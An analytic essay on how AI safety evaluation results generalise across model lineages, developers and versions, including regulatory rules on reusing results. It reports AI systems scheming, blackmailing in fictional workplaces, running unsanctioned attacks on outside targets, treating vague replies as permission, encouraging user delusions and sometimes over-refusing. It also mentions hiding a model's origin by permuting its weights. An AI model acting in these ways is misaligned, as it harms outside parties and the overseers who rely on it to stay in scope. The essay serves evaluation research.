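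Researchers also disagree about whether a shared base is necessary. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students with a different base from the teacher's acquired traits just as strongly as those with the same base, averaging 0.58 against 0.53. The paper's explanation is that models trained on similar text represent words in similar ways. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that also process images.

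Even so, these experiments give evaluators a reason to record both a model's base and its teacher. If a teacher has a hidden bias, the students most at risk are probably those that share its base, even if their training data looks harmless. DeepSeek used the same samples from an earlier model to train both DeepSeek-R1 and its Qwen students. Only DeepSeek-R1 shares that earlier model's base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so by this reasoning it is more exposed to the earlier model's hidden traits. Whether a student learns to refuse can depend on the visible content of its post-training data, so for refusals that data is probably a better guide than the base.

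### Finding undisclosed ancestors

Grouping results by lineage requires knowing each model's lineage, but published records of it are unreliable. A page about running DeepSeek's 7B student on AMD chips, also titled *DeepSeek-R1*, makes the mistake described earlier by listing the base as Qwen2.5-7B instead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A family tree compiled automatically from this page and DeepSeek's own would give the same model two different bases. It would also omit the teacher wherever a page names only the base.

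If both models' weights are public, an evaluator can test for a common origin directly. The units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so two independently trained models have no reason to resemble each other unit by unit. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. The evaluator measures how well corresponding units match, shuffles one model's units $N$ times and measures the match again each time. If $k$ of the shuffled versions match at least as well as the original, then

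$$p=\frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

For independent models, a $p$ below 0.05 occurs at most 5% of the time. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units without changing its behaviour, so the evaluator may first have to work out which units in the two models correspond.

Even a test with a low error rate can produce many false matches when there are many possible parents. Suppose a test detects 90% of true parents and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. An evaluator who compares one model with 1,000 candidates, including its one true parent, should expect about ten false matches and has a 10% chance of missing the true parent. To keep the chance of any false match below 5%, the evaluator would need a threshold of about 0.00005 for each comparison, and therefore at least 19,999 shuffles.

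Comparing weights can identify a model's base but usually not its teacher. DeepSeek's 7B student would match Qwen2.5-Math-7B because it started from that model's weights, but training on DeepSeek-R1's answers does not copy any of R1's weights. To look for a teacher, an evaluator can send the model and its suspected teacher the same prompts and check whether their answers agree more often than those of models known to be unrelated. High agreement could mean that one model taught the other, that both had the same teacher or that they trained on similar text.

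Evaluators can make only this weaker comparison for closed models, because they can't inspect the weights. The true parent may also be a model that the company never released, which leaves nothing to compare with. Safeguards can change the answers, and some services pass certain requests to a different model. Even customers who fine-tune a closed model may not know what changed. Nief and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their experiments because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

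## What does a result for a whole developer show?

The best argument for reporting safety results by developer is that one company makes most of the decisions that affect those results. It writes the policy on what its models should refuse, chooses the post-training, and decides when to release a model and with which safeguards. If those decisions lead to harm, the company is responsible, whichever of its models caused it.

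Companies also reuse safety work. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) that it found in earlier testing. A weakness found in one model can therefore lead to a fix in the next.

Anthropic describes a study that casts doubt on whether shared policies and methods largely determine how a company's models behave. If they did, two models from one company would resemble each other more than they resemble a competitor's models. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The study also found contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, the document that sets out how a company wants its models to behave. Two models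 trained on the same document can resolve a contradiction differently. But the researchers designed the scenarios to expose such conflicts, so models from one company probably agree more often on ordinary requests, where the policy is clear.

### Six models from two companies

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies have since released several newer generations of models, so the results are now useful mainly for showing how much one company's models can differ.

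OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, and the two Claude models can do either. Each company switched off some of its external safeguards for the exercise, and neither tested the other's consumer products.

The table combines findings from OpenAI (2025) with those from Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

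| Test | Run by | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | o3 cautious, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 permissive | Sonnet 4 about as cautious as o3, Opus 4 less so |
| Jailbreaks, StrongREJECT | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini robust, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much weaker | both robust |
| Jailbreaks, mathematics tutor | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini strong, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weaker | Sonnet 4 without reasoning far ahead of Opus 4 with it |
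| False claims about real people | OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 better than o3 and o4-mini | both make very few, but often refuse to answer |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 low, o4-mini high | Sonnet 4 low, Opus 4 with reasoning high |

In the misuse test, an AI agent played the user in simulated conversations and a Claude model scored the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks and developing spyware. A simple, direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 helped with many of the same requests but resisted more. The two most cautious models, Sonnet 4 and o3, were about equally cautious and came from different companies.

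The group "OpenAI's reasoning models" is also too broad. In their summary, Bowman and colleagues describe o3 and o4-mini as aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. Their detailed findings support this for o3 but not for o4-mini, which they group with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse.

OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, also differed from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own tests, but neither pair was always better. The reasoning models did much better on StrongREJECT, which consists of 60 prohibited questions, each in roughly 20 disguised versions. The order reversed when OpenAI asked for facts about real people without letting the models search the web. GPT-4o performed best of all six models, while o3 and o4-mini invented more. An average over OpenAI's four models would hide this reversal.

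To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times on each of 13 simulated tasks that tempt it to break a promise, sabotage work or lie about what it has done. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly. OpenAI found "almost no difference between providers", but each company had one model near the top and another near the bottom. As in the earlier example of invented developers with equal means, knowing which company made a model would have barely helped to predict its rate.

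The average over tasks can mislead in the same way. A model that schemes in every run of one task and never in the other 12 has an average rate of 7.7%, and so does a model that schemes in one run out of 13 on every task. OpenAI recognised that a few tasks could dominate the average, so it also counted the tasks on which each model's rate was zero, below 5% or below 50%.

Bowman and colleagues also summarise results from Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, in which a model in a fictional workplace can choose to do harm, for example by blackmailing someone. GPT-4.1 had roughly the same overall rate of concerning behaviour as Anthropic's Sonnet models. GPT-4o's rate was similar to or slightly lower than Claude Haiku 3.5's. In a version modified for reasoning models, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, although o3 had been more cautious than o4-mini about misuse. Bowman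 and colleagues regard these tests as proof that all the models will do harm in some situations, not as a measure of which model is worse.

The company predicted some other traits much better. On short factual questions, OpenAI's models almost always attempted an answer, whether or not they were reasoning models. Both Claude models often refused to answer rather than risk being wrong. They also mentioned consciousness about four times as often as OpenAI's models did. Willingness to answer and conversational style may depend more on choices a company makes for all its models, though two companies are too few to establish this. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did not always behave alike, however. Both refused 33% of history questions, but Opus 4 refused 62% of music questions and Sonnet 4 refused 81%.

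Every model from both developers except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The most worrying form, in which a model encourages a user's apparent delusions, was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. These were each company's more powerful general-purpose models, so a comparison by model type would have been more informative than one by developer.

### Tests that companies build around their own models

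The joint exercise is weaker evidence about which company is safer, because many of the tests came from one company's experience with its own models. In OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, for example, testers searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models disobey their standing instructions, and OpenAI then replayed the same conversations to the Claude models. The Claude models did best, as OpenAI had expected given how it chose the examples.

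Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, and their failures are independent. A tester who keeps only the prompts on which the first model fails will measure a failure rate of 100% for the first model and about 10% for the second. In practice the gap is smaller, because models often share weaknesses and their answers vary between attempts. OpenAI developed most of its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, so its models might have compared better with others on a neutral set of tasks. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude, which probably made Claude look worse.

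The tools that connect a model to a test can have the opposite effect. Anthropic's auditing system had models write their tool calls as ordinary text, in a format optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but the test software did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning between turns. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how capable the models were under those conditions.

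Automatic grading was another problem. On StrongREJECT, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The grader passed blunt refusals but often marked a model down for redirecting the user to something harmless. In one example, where a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, it passed Sonnet 4 for refusing outright but failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully.

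These errors were more common for the Claude models, which makes them a real example of the judge bias described earlier. The landlord example also shows that a grader can create a false difference between two models from the same company.

Both companies warn against precise comparisons between their models. The large differences between models from the same company are more trustworthy, because those models usually had the same prompts, tools and grader. But reasoning was on for some Claude results and off for others. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on, so a company-level result should state which setting the evaluator used.

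### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is independent of the developers, has tested several OpenAI models in the same way. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the models attacked software projects outside the scope of the difficult cybersecurity challenges they were given. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model interacted with, so no attack reached a real target. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off.

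According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

Chance can't explain the 22.9-point gap between Astra and Sol. Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. If the runs are independent, the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. Even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving effectively only 100 observations per model, the margin would be about 10 points.

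The mean of the three models' rates is 11.8%, which isn't close to any individual model's rate. The standard deviation is 15.4 points, so a prediction interval for OpenAI's next model runs from zero to about 88%. This calculation treats the three models as a random sample, but the rate rose with each release, so a later model's rate may well be above the mean. Three models are too few to show whether that rise is a trend or a coincidence.

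Adding one sentence to the instructions changed the attack rate more than the choice between Astra and Sol did. On the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). With an added sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 (8%). Anyone quoting the 29.2% as a fact about Astra, let alone about OpenAI, therefore needs to say how clearly the instructions defined the scope.

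The three models also differed in whether they asked for permission. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for approval of a specific action in 82% of runs, and the other two never did. The only reply Astra received was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. If OpenAI wanted all its models to ask before acting outside their scope, its training did not produce that behaviour consistently.

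Astra's higher rate may reflect greater skill at completing attacks rather than greater willingness to attack. Souly and colleagues note that models sometimes ran out of time at an earlier stage. A later AISI test suggests that Astra was far more skilled than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Saying that OpenAI's models can do this would be wrong for one of the three. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

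Astra commented more often than the other two that its environment might not be real, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase but can't say how much. They still consider the behaviour concerning, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Astra is better than Sol at respecting safety boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

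Both findings could be correct. OpenAI's simulation used its own coding tasks, which probably included much routine work. AISI chose situations where earlier attempts had failed and attacking an outsider offered a way forward. Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck. AISI was also looking for a type of failure it had already seen in other models, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its new model is an improvement. Without further tests, anyone who claims that Astra is safer or less safe than Sol has to say in which situation. OpenAI later decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but release GPT-6.1 Sol, which is another sign that its models differ in ways that matter to the company.

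### When one model represents a company

Many comparisons between companies compare only one model from each. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers an incident in July 2026, when models in an AISI cybersecurity test tried to compromise real people and organisations. AISI documented 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these counts cover one model from each company, they don't show that Anthropic's models in general are more than eight times as dangerous as OpenAI's.

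The counts don't support that. The researchers told Axios that the 19 actions belonged to a few connected behaviours, so they were not independent events. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, or about 17 runs per model if it divided them evenly. A count of actions also isn't a rate, because one run can produce many actions.

Even a reliable rate for each model tested would not support a conclusion about its developer as a whole. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's next flagship completed similar attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs. Someone who had judged OpenAI by Sol in July would have expected a much lower figure. The September test did not include any Anthropic model, so it can't show which company's models would now do worse.

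A short calculation shows how much the choice of model can matter. Suppose that developers A and B have average rates $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and that each tested model differs from its developer's average by an amount $u$. The observed gap is

$$r_A-r_B=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(u_A-u_B).$$

With one model per developer, an evaluator can't separate the two terms. If each developer's models vary with standard deviation $\tau$, the second term has a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt{2}$. Among AISI's three OpenAI models, $\tau$ is 15.4 points, which would make the second term's standard deviation about 22 points. Two developers with identical averages would often appear to be 20 points apart.

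Testing $K$ models from each company reduces the figure to $\tau\sqrt{2/K}$. To get it below 5 points, an evaluator would need about 19 models per company. However, an estimate of $\tau$ from three models is very rough, and other kinds of behaviour may vary far less. If $\tau$ were 3 points, one model per company would be enough to keep the figure below 5. But an evaluator who has tested only one model from each company can't tell whether $\tau$ is that small.

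The same caution applies to two studies described earlier. Zhang tested one model from each of six companies, so DeepSeek V3's poor results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's other models. In Contreras's ranking of 20 commercial models, each company's position depends on which of its models Contreras included. Contreras also has ties to the testing tool, and therefore an interest in showing that the tool can detect differences between models.

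A comparison based on one model per company can still answer a narrower question. A hospital choosing between two products needs results for those products under the conditions in which it will use them, but it doesn't need to know whether the companies' other models behave the same way.

### Grading the company itself

Some evaluators grade companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index that combines evidence about a company's governance with evidence about one of its leading models. Governance here means how a company manages risk, such as what it promises to do before a release and what it discloses afterwards. It is reasonable to grade a company on governance because governance belongs to the company and not to any single model.

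The difficulty comes from combining the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that a grader scores governance and model behaviour from 0 to 4 and gives them equal weight, which is an invented scheme and not the Index's own:

| Invented company | Governance | Tested model | Company grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Q | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose company P has good procedures but a model that behaves badly, while company Q has poor procedures but a model that behaves well. A customer who needs a safe model today should prefer Q's tested model. An investor or regulator thinking about the next five years might prefer P, if good procedures lead to better models over time. A single grade combining procedures and behavior helps neither of them, so the two separate scores should appear beside it.

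The grade also depends on which model represents the company. Replacing Sol with Astra would raise OpenAI's rate from 6.3% to 29.2% on AISI's test, but would improve the result on OpenAI's own coding simulation. Using the newest flagship is a sensible rule because it prevents the grader from picking a favourable model, but the flagship isn't necessarily typical of the company's models.

A developer's good governance can expose failures in its models. AISI tested Astra before release and could read its full written reasoning, access that presumably required OpenAI's cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI published unflattering results about their own models in the joint exercise. A fair governance score would credit the companies for this openness, even though the failures it revealed would lower a fair score for the models. A company that allowed no outside tests would earn no such credit, but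 it could keep its models' failures from being counted. If a grader treated missing evidence as neutral, the company would benefit from not allowing the tests.

A company grade can measure how well a company's visible practices meet the graders' standards. It can't show how likely one of the company's models is to help with a harmful request or attack an outside target. It also doesn't show whether the practices work. To find that out, researchers could compare governance scores with later, independent tests of several models from each company. With eight companies, they would need a strong correlation, above about 0.71, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

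## When may one model's results stand for another's?

Developers release more versions than anyone can test thoroughly, so they sometimes skip a test and rely on results for a related model. Those results are fairly strong evidence of what a model can do if the related model is more capable, but much weaker evidence of how a model tends to behave. European rules let developers reuse results for both purposes, under conditions that deal mainly with capability.

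### The EU's reference-model rule

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ basic calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how a developer can meet those duties. The Code's chairs say, in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, that they drafted the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies.

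The Code's glossary gives "model" two meanings. In a risk assessment, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. This breadth makes sense because a thief who steals the weights gets a model without its filters, and an assessment of the filtered version alone would miss that risk. In a comparison between models, the word means a single version, which avoids the problems of averages described earlier.

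A developer may treat a model as a **safe reference model** for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

- The developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment for the model, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. A model released before the Code's publication qualifies without this step.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
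- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On every relevant light-weight benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
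- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

The exception for older models is generous. GPT-4o came out before July 2025, so OpenAI could in principle use it as a reference model without having put it through the Code's assessment. However, Anthropic found that GPT-4o often gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, which might count as reasonable grounds for rejecting it.

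A similarly safe model doesn't need tests by independent outside evaluators. Its developer also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it after release or, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, publish a summary of its safety report. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. The developer still has to do its own assessment of the model and justify the comparison to the AI Office. But without a published summary, the public may never learn that one model's results stood in for another's. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a section on such models in an example safety framework for companies, so it presumably expects companies to use the rule.

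### How wide is a safety margin?

The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information, but it gives no figure. Suppose a developer decides that a new model may be at most 3 points more capable than the reference model. Finding no significant difference between them is not enough, because a small test rarely finds one. The developer should instead show that the true difference is probably below the limit:

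$$(\hat a_{\text{new}}-\hat a_{\text{ref}})+1.645\,SE<3\text{ points}$$

Here $\hat a$ is a model's observed score, $SE$ is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If each model answers about half of its own 400 questions correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the new model has to score at least 2.8 points lower than the reference model to pass. An equally able model would pass only about 20% of the time. With 4,000 questions each, the new model could score up to 1.2 points higher and still pass, and an equally able model would pass about 85% of the time. Light-weight benchmarks therefore have to be fairly large to be useful for this purpose, especially since the new model must pass on all of them.

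Small tolerances can also add up. If each new model may score 3 points above the last and then serve as the next reference model, the fifth new model could be 15 points above the original. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out. A developer can avoid it by always comparing new models with a model that outside evaluators have tested.

When a reference model loses its status, for example because of new evidence that it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. Several models may depend on the same reference model, so one mistaken assessment could leave all of them without adequate outside testing for six months. Other duties apply sooner. A serious incident involving one model can require the developer to update its reports on similar models, which the Code defines to include reference models and the models that rely on them.

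### When is it still the same model?

Under European law, two releases can count as one model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that produces the base model. Everything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. By this rule, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one model, although R1 gave unsafe answers clearly more often than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests.

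The Commission's earlier draft was narrower. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, it treated a company's modification of its own model as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original computing power. The final guidelines apply that threshold only to modifications by other companies, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A developer could now use more computing power on post-training than on the initial training run, and the result would still count as the same model.

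The Commission still expects developers to assess systemic risk continuously, so one test doesn't cover a model for its whole lifetime. Under the Code, a developer must update its report if further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish a new full assessment before release, though it can reuse any parts of the old one that are still appropriate. The legal definition of a model therefore includes a much wider range of versions than one set of results can safely cover.

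If a different company modifies the model, the European Commission asks whether the change is significant enough to make that company responsible as a developer. The usual sign is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the decision still depends on the individual case, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will not cross the threshold.

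By a rough calculation, most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training all of a model's weights takes computing power roughly in proportion to the amount of text. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, so another company would need about 4.9 trillion to reach a third. DeepSeek fine-tuned its distilled models on about 800,000 samples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would be 8 billion tokens, about 0.05% of 14.8 trillion.

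The fine-tuning experiments described earlier show that much smaller datasets can change a model's safety. A company that modifies a model this way would not normally become responsible for it as a developer. If the original developer follows the Code, it has to test its safeguards against fine-tuning attacks, but it can't test every version that others make.

The Commission set a high threshold to spare small companies the full set of duties. It also argues that the first developer can't reasonably foresee how the risk will change once a modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold. The threshold is defensible for deciding who has to file documents, but it is a poor test of whether the original model's refusal rate still applies.

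Responsibility can also be unclear when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the change. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, in another FAQ, the Commission also considers the degree of modification and control over the resulting system.

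These rules don't suit distillation well. When a developer adds up the computing power behind a student model, it must include the computing power used to generate private training samples, even those it later discarded, but not that used to train the teacher. Suppose training the teacher took $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and generating the samples and training the student took $10^{24}$ in total. The student would be well below the threshold for systemic risk even if it had learned many of the teacher's dangerous skills. The Commission can still designate such a model individually.

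The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a slip for 18 July 2025, the date on the European Commission's document. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page also mentions no revision. The AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act's rules in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later, on 24 August.

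### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law covers a company only if it used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself, so it normally doesn't cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

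California's rule is in one way closer than Europe's to how safety tests work. Covered developers have to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. In Europe, a new version can remain part of the same model throughout that model's life, although a material change still requires a new assessment. California's law doesn't say what makes a modification substantial. Large developers have to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide, so two companies could make the same change and only one publish a report.

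SB 53 doesn't mention distillation in its threshold or its reporting rule. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. This would have partly closed the gap left by the European method of counting, though not for models that are cheap to distill, such as one with 7 billion weights. New York later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, so the June 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to the final law.

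### How developers reuse results

Anthropic's August 2025 system card addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 relied partly on the assessment of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy at the time required a comprehensive new assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant at least four times the effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for better training methods, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither criterion but ran some tests anyway.

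Opus 4.1 was slightly stronger than its predecessor, so the predecessor's results could not show the most that Opus 4.1 could do. The argument for letting those results stand for Opus 4.1's depended on the improvement being small. Even a small improvement can matter if the older model was already close to a danger threshold, so the additional tests were worth running.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a stronger basis for reusing results, because the two models have identical weights. The cyber capability results for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off are a reasonable upper limit for Fable 5.1, since adding safeguards shouldn't make a model better at hacking. Using Fable 5.1's scores to estimate what Mythos 5.1 can do would have been badly wrong, because those scores mostly measured the older model that Fable 5.1's safeguards switched to.

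Even with identical weights, this argument works only for capability. The same switching slightly worsened some scores in Anthropic's behavioural audit, so a configuration with more safeguards can behave worse on some measures.

### What a stronger model can rule out

To infer a weaker model's capability from a stronger one's, an evaluator has to make two assumptions. Let $c$ be the best score that a skilled user could get out of a model, and $\hat c$ the score that the evaluator actually got. The difference $g$ is the elicitation gap, the ability that the test failed to bring out. Then

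$$c(\text{weak})\le c(\text{strong})=\hat c(\text{strong})+g.$$

Suppose a score of 60% on some test would indicate a dangerous skill, and the stronger model scores 50%. If the weaker model could outscore it by at most 5 points, the weaker model can't score above 55%, and the evaluator can rule out the danger without testing that model. If the margin could be as large as 15 points, the weaker model could score 65%, so the evaluator can't rule out the danger this way.

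A developer therefore has to test the stronger model as hard as someone determined to misuse it would. The Code requires this, and suggests giving the model more time to reason, better tools, and fine-tuning. It also calls for access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, since a refusal can look like a lack of skill. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's standard with what eight companies reported about one model each. Without details of this testing, an outsider can't judge whether the gap is 5 points or 15.

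The formula also assumes that the "weaker" model is weaker at the skill in question. A small model trained specially in biology may be better at it than a larger general model from the same company, even if it scores lower on every general benchmark. The Code's comparison works only if the benchmarks cover the dangerous skill. The limit can also become outdated if better tools appear after the stronger model's test, because the weaker model may be able to do more with them than the stronger one could without them.

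When these assumptions hold, capability alone is enough to answer some questions. The Code does not require theft protections for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from such a model, however it tends to behave.

A stronger model's results can stand for a weaker one's only when they show that the stronger model lacks a dangerous skill. If the stronger model has the skill, the weaker one may or may not have it, so the developer has to test the weaker model or give it the same safeguards as a precaution.

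### Why propensity has no upper limit

A model may be more willing to do harm than another model even if it is less able to. GPT-6 Sol did much worse than the more capable GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's computer-use stress test, but Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test for unsanctioned attacks. An evaluator who tested only Astra could have overestimated or underestimated the safety of its less capable relatives, depending on the test.

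The benchmark condition could sometimes favour the less safe model. Liu and colleagues compared five model series on JMedEthicBench, and larger models scored as safer in all five. If that pattern holds more widely, a smaller model will often meet the benchmark condition because it is less capable, but will refuse fewer harmful requests than the reference model.

The risk from misuse depends on both capability and propensity. Roughly, the share of harmful requests that give a misuser useful help is the share with which the model complies, multiplied by the share of those answers that work. Take two invented models:

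| Invented model | Complies with | Answers that work | Requests that give useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger reference model | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Weaker new model | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The new model scores lower on capability but gives useful help with harmful requests six times as often. A developer who compared only the capability scores would conclude that it is safer.

If the weaker model's answers almost never work, how often it refuses hardly matters. The Code probably relies so heavily on capability because it deals with severe risks, and for some of them, such as help with building a biological weapon, few models may have enough skill to matter. But its specified risks also include loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. A moderately capable model that often deceives people could contribute to either, so a lower capability score is much less reassuring for these risks.

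### Does "no known differences" fill the gap?

The condition that the developer must know of no relevant differences partly fills this gap. It explicitly covers propensities and safeguards, and it applies even if the new model scores lower on every benchmark, so an honest developer could not ignore a change in safety training. For example, DeepSeek knew that its distilled models had not received DeepSeek-R1's harmlessness training, and could have foreseen that they might refuse less often. They would fail this condition for any risk that depends on refusals, although they are probably too small to count as models with systemic risk.

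One model's results are weaker evidence about another model when the cause of a behavior isn't visible in the training recipe. OpenAI learned by testing GPT-6.1 Astra that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Developers can't predict such changes from a description of the model, because similarity within families is too irregular and some inherited traits are too hard to see in training data.

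Because of the word "known", a developer could also benefit from not looking. Other parts of the Code reduce this problem by still requiring the developer to evaluate the new model itself, including its propensities, and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The benchmark condition can also help, because its wording doesn't limit it to capability tests. A developer could include a rate of harmful compliance or deception, where a higher score means more danger. The Code should state explicitly that such measures can be included, because the condition discusses only increases in capability.

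Even then, the developer alone decides what counts as a known difference, and this is the point where the Code drops its requirement for outside evaluators. OpenAI and AISI, for example, reached opposite conclusions about Astra and Sol. Their disagreement shows that a company can test a propensity carefully and still miss a difference that an outsider finds, although Astra would not have qualified as a similarly safe model because it was much more capable than Sol.

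### Cost and delay

Reusing results can save a lot of time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A company that released six versions in a year and had each one tested in turn for 20 days would need 120 business days, or about half the working year. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment takes significant investment, and the Commission says that the field of outside evaluators is still developing. Experts who are testing a slightly modified small model have less time to test a new flagship.

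Delaying a release to repeat tests can also make users less safe. If the new version only fixes a known weakness, a month of testing keeps people on the weaker version for another month. When two versions are almost identical, the evaluator learns little more from testing both than from testing one.

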